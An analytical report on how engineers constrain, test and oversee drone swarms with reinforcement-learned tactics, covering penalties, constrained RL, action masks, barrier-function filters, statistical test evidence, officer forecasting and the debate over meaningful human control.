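The simplest method is to subtract reward for unwanted behavior during training. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, uses this method to train a simulated reconnaissance drone to reach a target area on a 10-by-10-kilometer battlefield while five enemy drones try to intercept it. The drone earns reward for approaching the target and loses some for entering an enemy's detection range or leaving the mission airspace. It succeeded in 88 percent of its test runs, but Fu and Yang don't report how often it left the airspace, so the success rate doesn't show that it stayed inside. The simulation also has no bystanders, so the boundary serves only to keep the drone on its mission and doesn't protect anyone outside it.

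A penalty for crossing a limit discourages crossing but does not prevent it. In the Institute of Automation's air combat study, victory is worth 600 points more than defeat after weighting. If the designers added a 20-point penalty for entering a no-fly zone, entering would still increase the expected reward whenever it raised the chance of winning by more than 20/600, or about 3.3 percentage points, ignoring discounting. A larger penalty would make crossings rarer, but it might also teach the aircraft to avoid fighting anywhere near the zone.

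### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning saves designers from having to guess the right penalty. They score violations separately from the reward, as a cost, and choose how much cost to tolerate. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J_R whose expected cost J_C stays within a budget d:

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The usual way to solve this combines the two in a formula called the Lagrangian, given here as in Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*:

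L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of a violation. After each round of training, the program changes the policy to raise L and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a mission costs 1 if the swarm crosses a boundary and 0 otherwise, so J_C is the share of missions with a crossing. The budget is 0.01, λ is 2 and η is 50. If the swarm crosses in 5 percent of missions, λ rises to 2 + 50 × 0.04 = 4. If the rate then falls to 0.5 percent, λ drops slightly, to 3.75. The price thus rises while violations are frequent and eases as the policy becomes safer, as *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) describes for a single drone.

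In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), Gu, Kuba and colleagues extended such limits to teams of agents. The corresponding author works at Peking University. One of their two methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian, adds these limits to MAPPO, which much of the Chinese air combat work is based on. They tested it on simulated robots, not on drones or in combat.

Suppose the limit allows the swarm to cross the boundary in 1 percent of missions, and the trained policy crosses at exactly that rate. Over 100 independent missions, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To keep that chance down to 1 percent, the designers would need a crossing rate of about one mission in 10,000.

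Averages can also hide how bad a violation is. If the cost is time spent outside the boundary, an average of one second per mission could mean one second every time or 100 seconds in one mission out of 100. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) notes that a limit on expected total cost can permit brief violations along a flight path, which may mean a crash near an obstacle. Its method instead trains against something closer to the worst moment of each flight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes limits on an expected cost from limits on a probability and limits that apply in every state.

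Even the average may exceed its limit. Gu and colleagues proved that an idealized version of their approach keeps every agent's expected cost within its limit after each update. The versions that run on a computer rely on approximations, because nobody can check how much a policy has changed in every possible situation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't guarantee hard constraints. The average also applies only to conditions like those in training. An enemy who keeps retreating across the boundary could push the crossing rate far above 1 percent even if the policy stayed the same.

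### Removing forbidden actions

An action mask prevents a policy from taking specified actions. A policy with a fixed list of commands gives each one a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces a forbidden command's score with minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. In the Institute of Automation's simulation, for example, a mask could remove "launch missile" from the ten commands until a person authorized the attack. The aircraft couldn't fire before then, even if its training had heavily rewarded firing.

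The harder part is deciding what to forbid. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) describes three levels of mask for a drone that moves between squares on a grid:

- The *valid* mask removes actions that make no sense, such as taking off while already flying.
- The *immediate* mask removes any move that would put the drone in a no-fly zone at the next step.
- The *invariant* mask removes any move after which the drone could no longer get back to a landing zone on its battery.

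For instance, if a drone has enough battery for ten more steps, the invariant mask allows it to move only to squares within nine steps of a landing zone.

Looking ahead matters even more for a fast aircraft, which can't stop at the edge of a square. An aircraft in a level turn flies a circle of radius V²/(g tan φ), where V is its speed, g is gravity and φ is its bank angle. At 180 meters per second, the starting speed in the Institute of Automation's battles, and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 1.9 km. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must begin its turn at least that far away, so a mask that forbids only the final step can't keep it inside.

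Some hard constraints serve purposes other than safety. The mask in *Integrated Communication and Control for Energy-Efficient UAV Swarms* (2025) stops a swarm from putting several users on the same radio channel, which protects the network rather than the drones or anyone below them.

### Written rules above the policy

Engineers can also use readable rules to control the learned policy. *Design and Verification of UAV Cooperative Defense Strategy Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Ke, 2025), from Xi'an Jiaotong University, describes a two-layer controller for a swarm in a simulated defensive battle. The upper layer analyzes the situation and schedules the drones. The lower layer chooses each drone's actions using QMIX, in which each drone scores its own actions.

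One version of the upper layer follows written rules, and the other uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates the enemy's unseen intention from the movements the swarm can observe. Both beat QMIX alone on cooperation, efficient use of resources and generalization, and the win rate rose dramatically. The hidden Markov version did best, so the designers would have to give up some performance to keep the more readable rules.

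Li and colleagues added the upper layer to win more battles, and they don't present it as a safety limit for the drones or for people. It could serve as one, since a layer that schedules drones could be set never to send any to a particular area. But the lower policy still chooses the drones' actions, so this rule would limit only where drones are assigned unless something also stopped them from leaving those areas.

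In *Rule and intelligence coupling constraint training method for UAV swarm confrontation* (2023), Gao, Xiang and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) applied rules directly to the drones' actions, because they had found it hard to control speed and attack angle precisely through rewards. They trained the swarm, wrote rules to fix the problems they saw, and trained it again, repeating the cycle as needed. The simulated red swarm's win rate rose from 53 to 79 percent. The rules were meant to improve combat performance, not to protect bystanders. The researchers' difficulty with rewards is good evidence that penalties are an imprecise tool, because they wanted the limits for their own side's benefit and still couldn't get them from rewards alone.

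### Correcting commands in flight

A safety filter sits between the policy and the flight controls. It passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and γ is a positive constant. In other words, the drone may approach the limit, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must do so. Suppose h is the distance to a geofence (a boundary defined by coordinates) and γ is 0.5 per second. At 100 meters the drone may approach at up to 50 meters per second, at 20 meters it may approach at 10, and at the fence it may not approach at all. If the policy orders 30 meters per second at a distance of 20 meters, the filter cuts the approach speed to 10. Real filters also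 have to allow for the drone's limited ability to brake.

The best flight evidence comes from the United States. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter in September 2024 on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. At every moment, the filter works out where a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, would take the aircraft. It finds the smallest safety margin m along that path and then blends two commands:

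command = (1 − b) × pilot's command + b × backup command, with b = e^(−βm)

If the margin m is in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup maneuver's share is less than 1 percent at a margin of 10 seconds, 37 percent at 2 seconds and 100 percent at zero.

The pilot tried to cross the geofence and to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within the geofence and the altitude limits in all 14 tests. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumes. That model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so the mathematical guarantee holds only as far as those simplifications are accurate. Engineers can allow for small errors by placing the fence some distance inside the real boundary.

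A person flew these tests, but the filter treats commands the same way whatever their source, so the result is encouraging for trained policies too. The result is much less informative about swarms because only one aircraft was tested, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance with nearby aircraft to future work.

Chinese groups have concentrated on that problem. *Control Barrier Function-Based Collision Avoidance Guidance Strategy* (2024), from NUDT, applies barrier functions to fixed-wing drones that chase or flee from one another. *Safe Cooperative Pursuit for Multi-UAV Systems* (2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology, describes a similar approach for drones that pursue several targets together, and includes both simulations and physical experiments. The limit in the NUDT work protects the drones from collisions, and "safe" presumably means much the same in the Harbin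 work. Fu and Yang's airspace penalty, a soft constraint, is the closest thing to a geofence in the Chinese combat studies covered here.

### What a filter can recognize

A filter can enforce a limit only on what it can measure. A geofence, for example, relies on a reading of the drone's position. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift that reading by 2 km, the filter will keep the drone inside a boundary that is 2 km out of place.

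Protecting people is harder, because the drone has to find them first. Deng, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *TRUST-UP*, designed a filter for a learned pursuit policy, with people in mind. The researchers work in Singapore and at Georgia Tech. For each person, obstacle or other aircraft, the filter uses

h = (distance)² − r²

where r is the distance to keep, with a larger r for people than for objects. In simulation, every pursuer receives synchronized estimates of where everything relevant is, and the design assumes known maximum speeds and accelerations for other aircraft. A drone over a battlefield would have to get this information from its own sensors or over radio links that the enemy may be jamming. If its camera misses a person behind smoke, the filter has no h for that person and will approve a command to fly straight at them.

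"Do not attack civilians" is even harder to write as a barrier function because, unlike distance, civilian status can't simply be measured. It requires a judgment about who someone is and what they are doing. A filter could block attacks on anything a classifier labels "civilian", but it would repeat the classifier's mistakes.

Limits can also conflict. In the system by Deng and colleagues, a pursuer must keep its target within sensor range and keep its distance from others. Suppose it must stay within 10 meters of the target and at least 15 meters from any person. If the target moves to within 3 meters of a bystander, the pursuer can be at most 13 meters from the bystander, so it cannot satisfy both limits. Deng and colleagues add a switching rule that makes such conflicts less likely, under stated assumptions. For a weapon, somebody would have to decide before launch which limit to break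 if it cannot meet both.

### Limits outside the software

Fuel, payload and time limits work even if the policy, the filter and the sensors all fail. A drone that flies at 30 meters per second with battery for 20 minutes can cover at most 36 km in still air. A tailwind of 10 meters per second adds 12 km. A drone without a warhead can't detonate one. On an armed drone, a timer on a separate circuit can disarm the warhead after ten minutes, regardless of the policy's output. The timer could fail, but it is simple enough for engineers to examine and test without understanding the neural network.

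These limits give the strongest guarantees but the least control over what the swarm does within them. A battery that limits drones to a 36 km radius still lets them reach about 4,100 square kilometers, and it does not prevent them from striking a school bus instead of a tank in that area. A commander can make such limits more useful by launching where few people are within range, such as over open sea.

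### When every drone obeys and the swarm doesn't

Limits on individual drones don't necessarily limit the swarm. Suppose a commander wants to cut the power to an airbase for a day. The base shares a substation with a town. Losing two of the substation's transformers would black out the base, while losing all 20 would leave the town's hospital without mains power for months. The commander therefore wants no more than two destroyed. But if each of 20 drones may destroy one transformer, the swarm can destroy all 20 without any drone exceeding its limit.

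A shared counter could stop the attack after the second strike, but it needs working radio links, and several drones may fire before the first report arrives. The commander could instead arm only two drones. That limit still works under jamming, but if the enemy shoots those two down, the other 18 can't complete the attack.

Gu and colleagues recognize the general problem and give the example of two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction without knowing about the other. But their formulation sets separate cost limits for each agent, and each cost depends on the overall situation and that agent's action. A limit on total damage would need a cost for the whole team, and the training algorithm would then have to determine which agents caused a violation.

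Zheng and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied safety limits in robots that carry a load together. If the load gets too close to an obstacle and training penalizes all the robots equally, they can deadlock, even though only one needed to push sideways. Their program calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin and divides the penalty in proportion. If the effects are 6, 3 and 1, the robots receive 60, 30 and 10 percent of the penalty. In the carrying task, the team finished safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as teams trained with other constrained methods. This is still a soft constraint, because the penalty shapes the policy during training and nothing blocks a violation afterwards.

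*Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms*, a Chinese study from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shenzhen MSU-BIT University, does put a hard constraint on a swarm, in this case one that defends against another swarm. As the policy assigns targets, a mask screens out unavailable interceptors and prevents overlapping fire. The mask is meant to use the interceptors well, not to protect people or property. But a similar mask could block a third strike on the substation, as long as one program made all the assignments and the drones kept to them.

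### Do limits cost combat performance?

Officers might object that a tightly limited swarm will lose to one without limits, and the published results are mixed. In *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, a 2025 study of drones that keep their radio links working under jamming, the learned policy performed best when the drones were allowed to collide. When they had to avoid collisions, the reward was lower and unstable in unfamiliar situations. Part of that gap is artificial because real drones stop relaying anything once they collide.

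At NUDT, by contrast, rules raised the win rate by 26 percentage points. But Gao and colleagues wrote those rules to fix problems they had seen in combat. A rule that keeps drones away from a village has a different purpose and may well lower the win rate. None of the Chinese studies described here measured how such a rule affects the win rate.

A badly designed filter can reduce performance without improving safety. Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, found cases in which a barrier function classified two fixed-wing aircraft as unsafe no matter how far apart they started. In other cases, the aircraft came closer to a collision when the barrier function was used than when it wasn't. The X-62A's filter began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up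 and down as control shifted between pilot and filter.

A policy trained without a filter could push against a limit in the same way. If the filter is present during training, the policy can learn to fight within the limits, which should reduce how much performance the filter takes away. The policy may also learn to rely on the filter, for instance by flying at the fence at full speed because the filter has always turned it away. If the filter failed, such a policy would be more dangerous than one trained without the filter.

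An enemy who discovers a limit can also use it to make the swarm less effective. If a swarm never fires within 500 meters of a hospital, the enemy can park missile launchers 400 meters from one. Keeping the exact distance secret would help for a while, but the enemy can learn it by watching where the swarm turns back.

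## How can a swarm with learned tactics be tested?

To test a learned tactic, engineers have to let the whole swarm fight many times against different enemies, whereas they can test a warhead's disarming timer on a workbench. Chinese researchers have proposed ways of testing swarms, and a professional society published standards in 2025. Most of the indicators in these proposals and standards measure performance, and very few measure how well a person can predict the swarm or whether it obeys limits.

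### Why missile tests are a poor model

Testing a few drones from a swarm is less informative than firing a few missiles from a production line, where the maker can expect the rest to behave much the same. Some of a swarm's abilities exist only in the group. In the Atlas demonstration, for example, some drones circled in reserve, ready to replace any that the enemy destroyed, according to *Large-scale, fully autonomous!*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

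Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020), at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, give another example in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*. Their group had found that one radar transmitter working with four receivers on other aircraft detects stealth aircraft fairly well if the formation is suitable. Scoring each aircraft separately and adding up the scores would miss this ability. They conclude that testers must judge a swarm as a whole, in motion and against an opponent. The result then depends on which opponent the testers choose, and a real enemy can change tactics after watching the swarm.

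Retraining a swarm to fix its behavior in one situation may also change its behavior in others, so testers can't easily tell which tests to repeat. Strictly, the earlier test results apply only to the swarm as it was before retraining.

### What Chinese testers propose

Liang, Hou and colleagues divide swarm testing into tests of the communication network, the algorithms and the group's capability. For the network, they measure how evenly influence is spread among the drones:

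D = −Σᵢ Sᵢ ln Sᵢ

Here Sᵢ is drone i's share of the total influence. It depends on how many links the drone has and how much less efficient the network becomes without it. D is highest when all the drones have equal influence. For 100 drones, that maximum is ln 100, or 4.61. The researchers simulated two random networks of 100 drones, which had D values of 4.41 and 4.49. The network with the higher value kept more drones connected, both when drones failed at random and when an attacker targeted the most influential ones. That fits the theory, but two networks are a very small sample.

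For the algorithms, they add reliability, portability and explainability to the usual measures, such as correctness and speed. They define explainability as being able to trace and understand how inputs lead to outputs, but give no way to score it. They do give a detailed formula for rating a swarm's search for targets, based on distance, time and the length of the drones' paths.

In 2020 they found that China's swarm testing lacked a theory, standards, general-purpose test environments and a method for judging how well a swarm cooperates in combat. Progress since then seems to have been slow. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, still describe unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. He, Shu and colleagues (2025), at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, report in *Research on the Comprehensive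 Test Standard for UAV Swarm* that test methods vary and that no system of standards exists yet.

He, Shu and colleagues propose such a system, with separate tests for emergent abilities, algorithms and the interaction between people and the swarm. They also want to link real drones, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in a single exercise. Ten real drones could fly as part of a swarm of a hundred, which would be much cheaper than flying all hundred. But the real drones would react to simulated teammates, so errors in the simulation would affect the result.

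In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, published several standards for cooperating drones, ground vehicles and boats. *Verification testing* (2025) sets out three stages:

1. Simulate the whole system on a computer.
2. Connect real hardware, such as the flight computer, to the simulation.
3. Test real vehicles, including in contests such as surrounding a moving target or coping with jamming.

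The standard requires a system to pass a review after each stage before it moves to the next. Tests must cover communication delays of 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, loss of satellite navigation and the failure of individual vehicles. They must also be run in at least three conditions: clear daylight, rain at dusk and fog at night. But the standard doesn't set a minimum number of runs or a required level of statistical confidence, and it doesn't specify which tests to repeat after retraining.

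It is also a group standard. Industry associations write these standards, and their use is voluntary, according to CCTV News's *From "Guide" to "Norm"* (2026). China had more than 131,000 of them by the end of August 2026, and regulators in five pilot regions had scrapped 6,671 that broke the rules. Good ones can later become national standards. The published standard shows what Chinese testers consider good practice, but it does not establish what a weapon must pass, because the PLA may well have its own secret requirements.

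Researchers have not settled on size categories for swarms. *Verification testing* puts any test with more than 20 vehicles in its largest class. He, Shu and colleagues call any swarm of fewer than 64 drones small and reserve their largest class for more than 512. The Atlas system, with 96 drones, would be in the largest class under the first scheme and the second-smallest under the second.

China also opened a test base for uncrewed equipment in Ngari, Tibet, in September 2025, at more than 4,500 meters above sea level, according to Army Recognition's *China opens Tibet high-altitude drone test base to shape next-gen drone designs* (2025). Thin air and cold turbulence are a hard test of engines, wings and batteries, but testing tactics also requires a capable enemy. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with tests of military equipment in general in *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法*,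 a paper on choosing indicators for operational tests. They write that some so-called operational tests are only performance tests in extreme environments, because the indicators have too little to do with the mission.

### Performance, predictability and limits

In September 2026, CETC, the state electronics group, listed five capabilities that determine whether a swarm is effective in battle: survivability, situational awareness, planning and decision-making, mission execution, and autonomous learning and evolution. According to Liang, CETC warned that a swarm that looks impressive may not be effective, and called for frequent demonstrations and realistic drills.

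All five are about performance, so a swarm could do well on every one and still surprise its commander or cross a boundary. The fifth could make testing harder, because a swarm that kept learning in service would drift from the version that passed. CETC describes fully autonomous learning in service as a future goal, so for now engineers can still freeze a policy before testing it.

The other Chinese lists have a few indicators that come closer to what a commander needs.

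| Source | Mostly measures | Closest to predictability | Closest to obeying limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Hou and colleagues | Network, algorithm and group performance | Reliability and explainability, without a score for explainability | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sensing, decisions, attack, survival, communication | Stability of a formation | Collision avoidance and safety if a drone hits the ground |
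| *Verification testing* | Sensing, planning and control | "Behavior consistency" | Keeping a safe distance from obstacles |
| CETC | Combat effectiveness | None | None |

Behavior consistency is the most promising of these. *Verification testing* defines it as the share of the vehicles' decisions that fully match the expected cooperative strategy. If officers wrote down that strategy before the test, the score would measure how well they had predicted the swarm. But the standard doesn't specify who sets the expectation. The companion standard, *Effectiveness evaluation* (2025), defines the term instead as how often the vehicles' direction, speed and formation fit together. By that definition, a swarm could score 100 percent while flying in formation toward the wrong place.

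*Effectiveness evaluation* also measures how closely vehicles follow their planned paths and timings. This measure helps predict a swarm's behavior when a person has read the plan, but it is much less useful when the swarm generates its own plan in flight and revises it every few seconds.

The limits in these lists mostly protect the vehicles. Neither standard includes a score for whether a swarm stays inside a geofence, holds fire until it has permission, or returns when ordered. Testers following *Verification testing* order some vehicles to leave the network or go to sleep to measure how quickly the others reconnect. They could use the same test to record whether each vehicle obeyed and how long it took to do so with the radio links jammed.

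*Effectiveness evaluation* combines its indicators into one weighted score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.75 or higher earns the top grade, "swarm intelligence", which the standard associates with advanced emergence. A weighted average is a poor way to judge limits, which should be tested separately as pass or fail. Suppose testers added obedience to a geofence as an indicator with a weight of 5 percent. A swarm that always crossed the fence but scored 0.9 on everything else would get 0.855 and still earn the top grade.

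The standard's method of choosing weights could make this worse. It combines experts' ranking of the indicators with a calculation that gives more weight to indicators on which the tested systems differ. If every tested swarm stayed inside the fence equally often, the calculation alone would give that indicator no weight, though a high ranking from the experts could offset this.

Other Chinese work also focuses on whether the swarm succeeds. *Programming UAV swarm operational test based on mission reliability* (2025), from the National University of Defense Technology, plans tests around how reliably a swarm completes its mission. In *Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (2025), Shen, Ma and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University developed a score for how robust a swarm is under different kinds of attack. They use Shapley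 values to explain the score, which could show testers what makes a swarm fragile, but a robust swarm may still fail to follow orders.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose testers do check a limit, and the swarm never breaks it. If the true chance of a violation in each run is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

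(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If the rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. The real rate may be far lower, or zero, but the testers can't establish that from the runs alone.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate | Expected violations in 500 launches at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 70 |
| 100 | 3% | 15 |
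| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

A thousand test runs without a violation are still compatible with a 78 percent chance of at least one violation in 500 launches. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the violation, since attacking a bus is far more serious than drifting 10 meters over a boundary at sea.

Testers can run large numbers of battles in simulation. At the speed Sun and Tan measured for ten aircraft on each side, a 15-minute battle takes about 41 seconds on one desktop processor, so 1,000 battles take about 11 hours and 30,000 take two weeks. In real flight, 1,000 runs with 96 drones would mean 96,000 flights. Testers might manage 20 runs, which by themselves can't rule out a violation rate of 14 percent.

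For a question about launches, each launch of all 96 drones counts as one test, not 96. The formula requires independent runs, and drones that share a policy also share its mistakes.

Test conditions also have to resemble those of real use. Suppose a swarm never leaves its area when satellite navigation works but does so in 20 percent of launches when an enemy jams it. A thousand test runs without jamming would show no violations, which gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the violation rate. If the enemy jams half of the real launches, the true rate is 10 percent. More runs without jamming would only make the testers more confident in the wrong rate. An error in the simulator causes the same problem because it affects all 30,000 runs.

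Retraining can make a clean test record misleading, even when the tests are realistic. Suppose engineers run 1,000 tests, retrain the swarm if they see any violation, and then run 1,000 more. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.3 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the engineers test 20 versions that all have this violation rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. A commander therefore needs to know how many versions failed before this one passed. The engineers could also keep a final set of tests that they run only once, on the version they intend to use.

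### Searching for failures

Random runs are inefficient for finding rare failures. Suppose a swarm breaks a limit only when a delayed message, a lost drone and a particular enemy turn coincide, which happens on average once in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 random runs would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure.

A program can look for such cases deliberately. It varies the wind, the sensor errors, the losses and the enemy's moves, and scores each run by how close the swarm came to breaking the limit. If one run ends 400 meters inside a geofence and another ends 50 meters inside, the program tries more variations of the second run. It continues until a drone crosses the fence or the computing time runs out.

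American researchers, including Ritchie Lee and Mykel Kochenderfer, developed adaptive stress testing to find failures in a system that keeps airliners from colliding. Their program earns reward for causing a near-collision and loses some for relying on improbable events. It therefore searches for the most likely way the system could fail, which is more useful to engineers than a failure that occurs only in very improbable conditions. A version for swarms would have much more to vary, since every drone and every enemy adds possibilities.

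Liang, Hou and colleagues want tests to find out where an algorithm works, where it doesn't and which inputs make it fail. A failure search is meant to do this, though they don't describe a program for it. The testers in *Verification testing* inject faults they chose in advance, which checks for problems they already expect. A search is more likely to find unexpected problems, as the trained adversaries did against the Go program KataGo.

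A search for failures can't replace random runs, because it doesn't measure how often a failure happens. If it finds 50 ways to make a swarm cross a boundary, all 50 might be extremely rare, or one might occur every week. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that the swarm is safe, since a better search might find one.

Testers can combine the two by running extra tests in dangerous conditions and then correcting for how rare those conditions are. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1 percent of launches, and the swarm crosses its boundary in 50 of 500 gusty test runs but in none of 500 calm ones. The estimated overall violation rate is 0.01 × 10 percent, or 0.1 percent. A thousand random runs would include only about ten gusty ones and would have a 37 percent chance of showing no violations. The correction works for gusts because testers can estimate their frequency from weather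 records, but they have no such records for what an enemy will do in the next war.

### Testing the people

Besides testing the swarm itself, testers could measure how well commanders predict what it will do. Before each run, they could show officers the mission, the area and what is known about the enemy, then ask them to estimate the probability that, for example, every drone will stay north of the river or the swarm will attack only the radar.

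The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The table shows three officers who each forecast ten runs.

| Forecast that the swarm stays north of the river | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | It stayed in 9 of 10 runs | 0.09 |
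| 50% every time | Any result | 0.25 |
| 99% every time | It stayed in 7 of 10 runs | 0.29 |

The third officer would have done better by guessing 50 percent. Such overconfidence is dangerous in someone who authorizes attacks, and a test of the swarm alone would not reveal it. Testers should also compare the officers with a simple rule, such as always forecasting the average from past runs, because an officer who can't beat that rule hasn't learned to predict when the swarm will misbehave.

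The forecasts should include opponents that the officers haven't seen the swarm fight, because otherwise the officers could forecast correctly just by remembering old results. Most of the forecasts should be about the swarm's effects rather than its maneuvers.

The two Chinese standards don't include a test like this, and the review by Liang, Hou and colleagues doesn't either. The proposal by He, Shu and colleagues also lacks one, although it would test how people interact and cooperate with a swarm. The only forecasts the standards grade are the system's own. *Verification testing* measures how often a swarm correctly recognizes the enemy's intentions and how many of its warnings come true.

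The 2022 study on explaining multi-agent policies came closer, because it counted people's correct answers about what a group of agents would do. But the people answering the questionnaire didn't have to give probabilities or take responsibility for the outcome. A military version would need real officers, realistic time pressure and a swarm they might have to launch. It would also have to be repeated after the swarm was substantially retrained, since an officer who had learned to predict the old policy could be confidently wrong about the new one.

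## Is authorizing a swarm with learned tactics still human control?

Even an officer who forecasts a swarm well in tests may not control what happens after launch. Diplomats and campaigners call the standard at stake "meaningful human control", and *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* describes widespread skepticism that militaries can use robot swarms in keeping with the laws of war. Applied to learned tactics, the argument runs as follows:

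1. A commander who authorizes an attack controls it only if the commander can foresee its effects well enough to judge them.
2. Nobody can foresee well enough the tactics that a swarm has learned by fighting simulated opponents.
3. Someone who can't foresee the swarm's tactics can't foresee its effects.
4. So a commander who authorizes such a swarm does not control the attack.

The third premise is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because control requires foreseeing the swarm's effects, while the doubt about learning is about its tactics.

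### Does control require foresight?

The ICRC wants commanders to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon because, in its view, the attack begins then and no person makes any choices afterwards. If the commander can't understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, the ICRC considers using it little different from "blind firing".

Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, reached a similar view. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) summarized 15 of the institute's studies and concluded that human control always depends on appropriate predictability and understandability.

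The word "appropriate" matters because no commander foresees everything. An artillery officer knows only that most shells will land near the aim point, not where each one will land, yet few people would say the officer has lost control of the guns. The ICRC (2021) likewise accepted that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable, and proposed banning those whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, but there is no fixed threshold. Spazian and colleagues note that predictability depends partly on the user and the surroundings, so the same swarm may be predictable enough for an officer who has trained with it at sea but not for a newcomer using it in a city.

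Control requires the ability to influence an outcome as well as foresee it. A commander can always decline to launch the swarm or choose a narrower mission, but stopping it after launch usually requires a working radio link. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), engineers at the state electronics group CETC said on state television in 2026 that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". If so, jamming could block a recall without stopping the attack, which makes the commander's judgment at launch even more important.

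Some control comes from people who acted long before the launch. Spazian and colleagues describe the human role as "distributed" among political leaders, developers, operators and commanders. Engineers choose the reward, for example, and someone sets the geofence. But *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military website Grounded Curiosity, argues that such earlier input can't replace control at the time of use, which requires understanding both the weapon and its surroundings. This seems right, because engineers who choose a reward can't know whether refugees will be on a particular road on the day of an attack.

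A commander who lacks control can still be responsible. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox: it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure they couldn't have specifically anticipated, yet all autonomous systems sometimes fail, and knowing this may be reason enough to anticipate harm. Suppose tests show that a swarm leaves its area in one launch out of a hundred, and the engineers can't find out why. A commander who launches the swarm beside a town can't foresee whether that launch will go wrong, but is still knowingly accepting the risk.

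### Are learned tactics really unforeseeable?

People can sometimes foresee a swarm's learned tactics, because engineers can freeze a policy and run it again, and some learned tactics resemble ones that pilots already use. The claim that nobody can foresee them is much more plausible when the enemy is unfamiliar, since a policy's tactics and win rate can both change a great deal with the opponent.

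UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020) reports that some experts consider emergent swarm behavior inherently unpredictable, while others think people can predict simple patterns but not the details. Some also argue that people are good at spotting patterns, so they may be well suited to recognizing what a swarm is doing. That skill would help someone supervising a swarm in flight, but not someone deciding whether to launch it, who has to choose before seeing what it does.

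How predictable a swarm is also depends on how it is organized. UNIDIR compares four arrangements:

- One robot receives the orders and directs all the others.
- Several "squad leaders" direct smaller groups.
- The whole swarm receives an order, and each robot decides how to carry it out.
- Each robot carries a library of programmed behaviors, and the operator selects one.

A swarm with a single leader is relatively predictable, but an enemy can cripple it by destroying the leader. A swarm in which every robot decides for itself is more resilient and harder to predict. A swarm whose members coordinate only by reacting to one another is the hardest to predict. UNIDIR considers this extremely difficult even when the designers know exactly what each robot can do.

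The Institute of Automation's simulated aircraft are close to this case, since they have no leader and exchange no messages. But drones that follow written rules can be organized the same way, so part of the unpredictability comes from decentralization rather than learning. Learning adds another problem, because nobody can look up the rules the drones follow.

The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that go on learning after launch, which a swarm with a frozen policy doesn't do.

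### A flight plan or a box

When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, someone asked for a flight plan for each drone. None existed, because the drones choose their own paths as they fly. According to UNIDIR, planners had to change their thinking from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", meaning a limited area in which the swarm may operate. Fighter crews already work this way, searching assigned boxes for targets not yet located.

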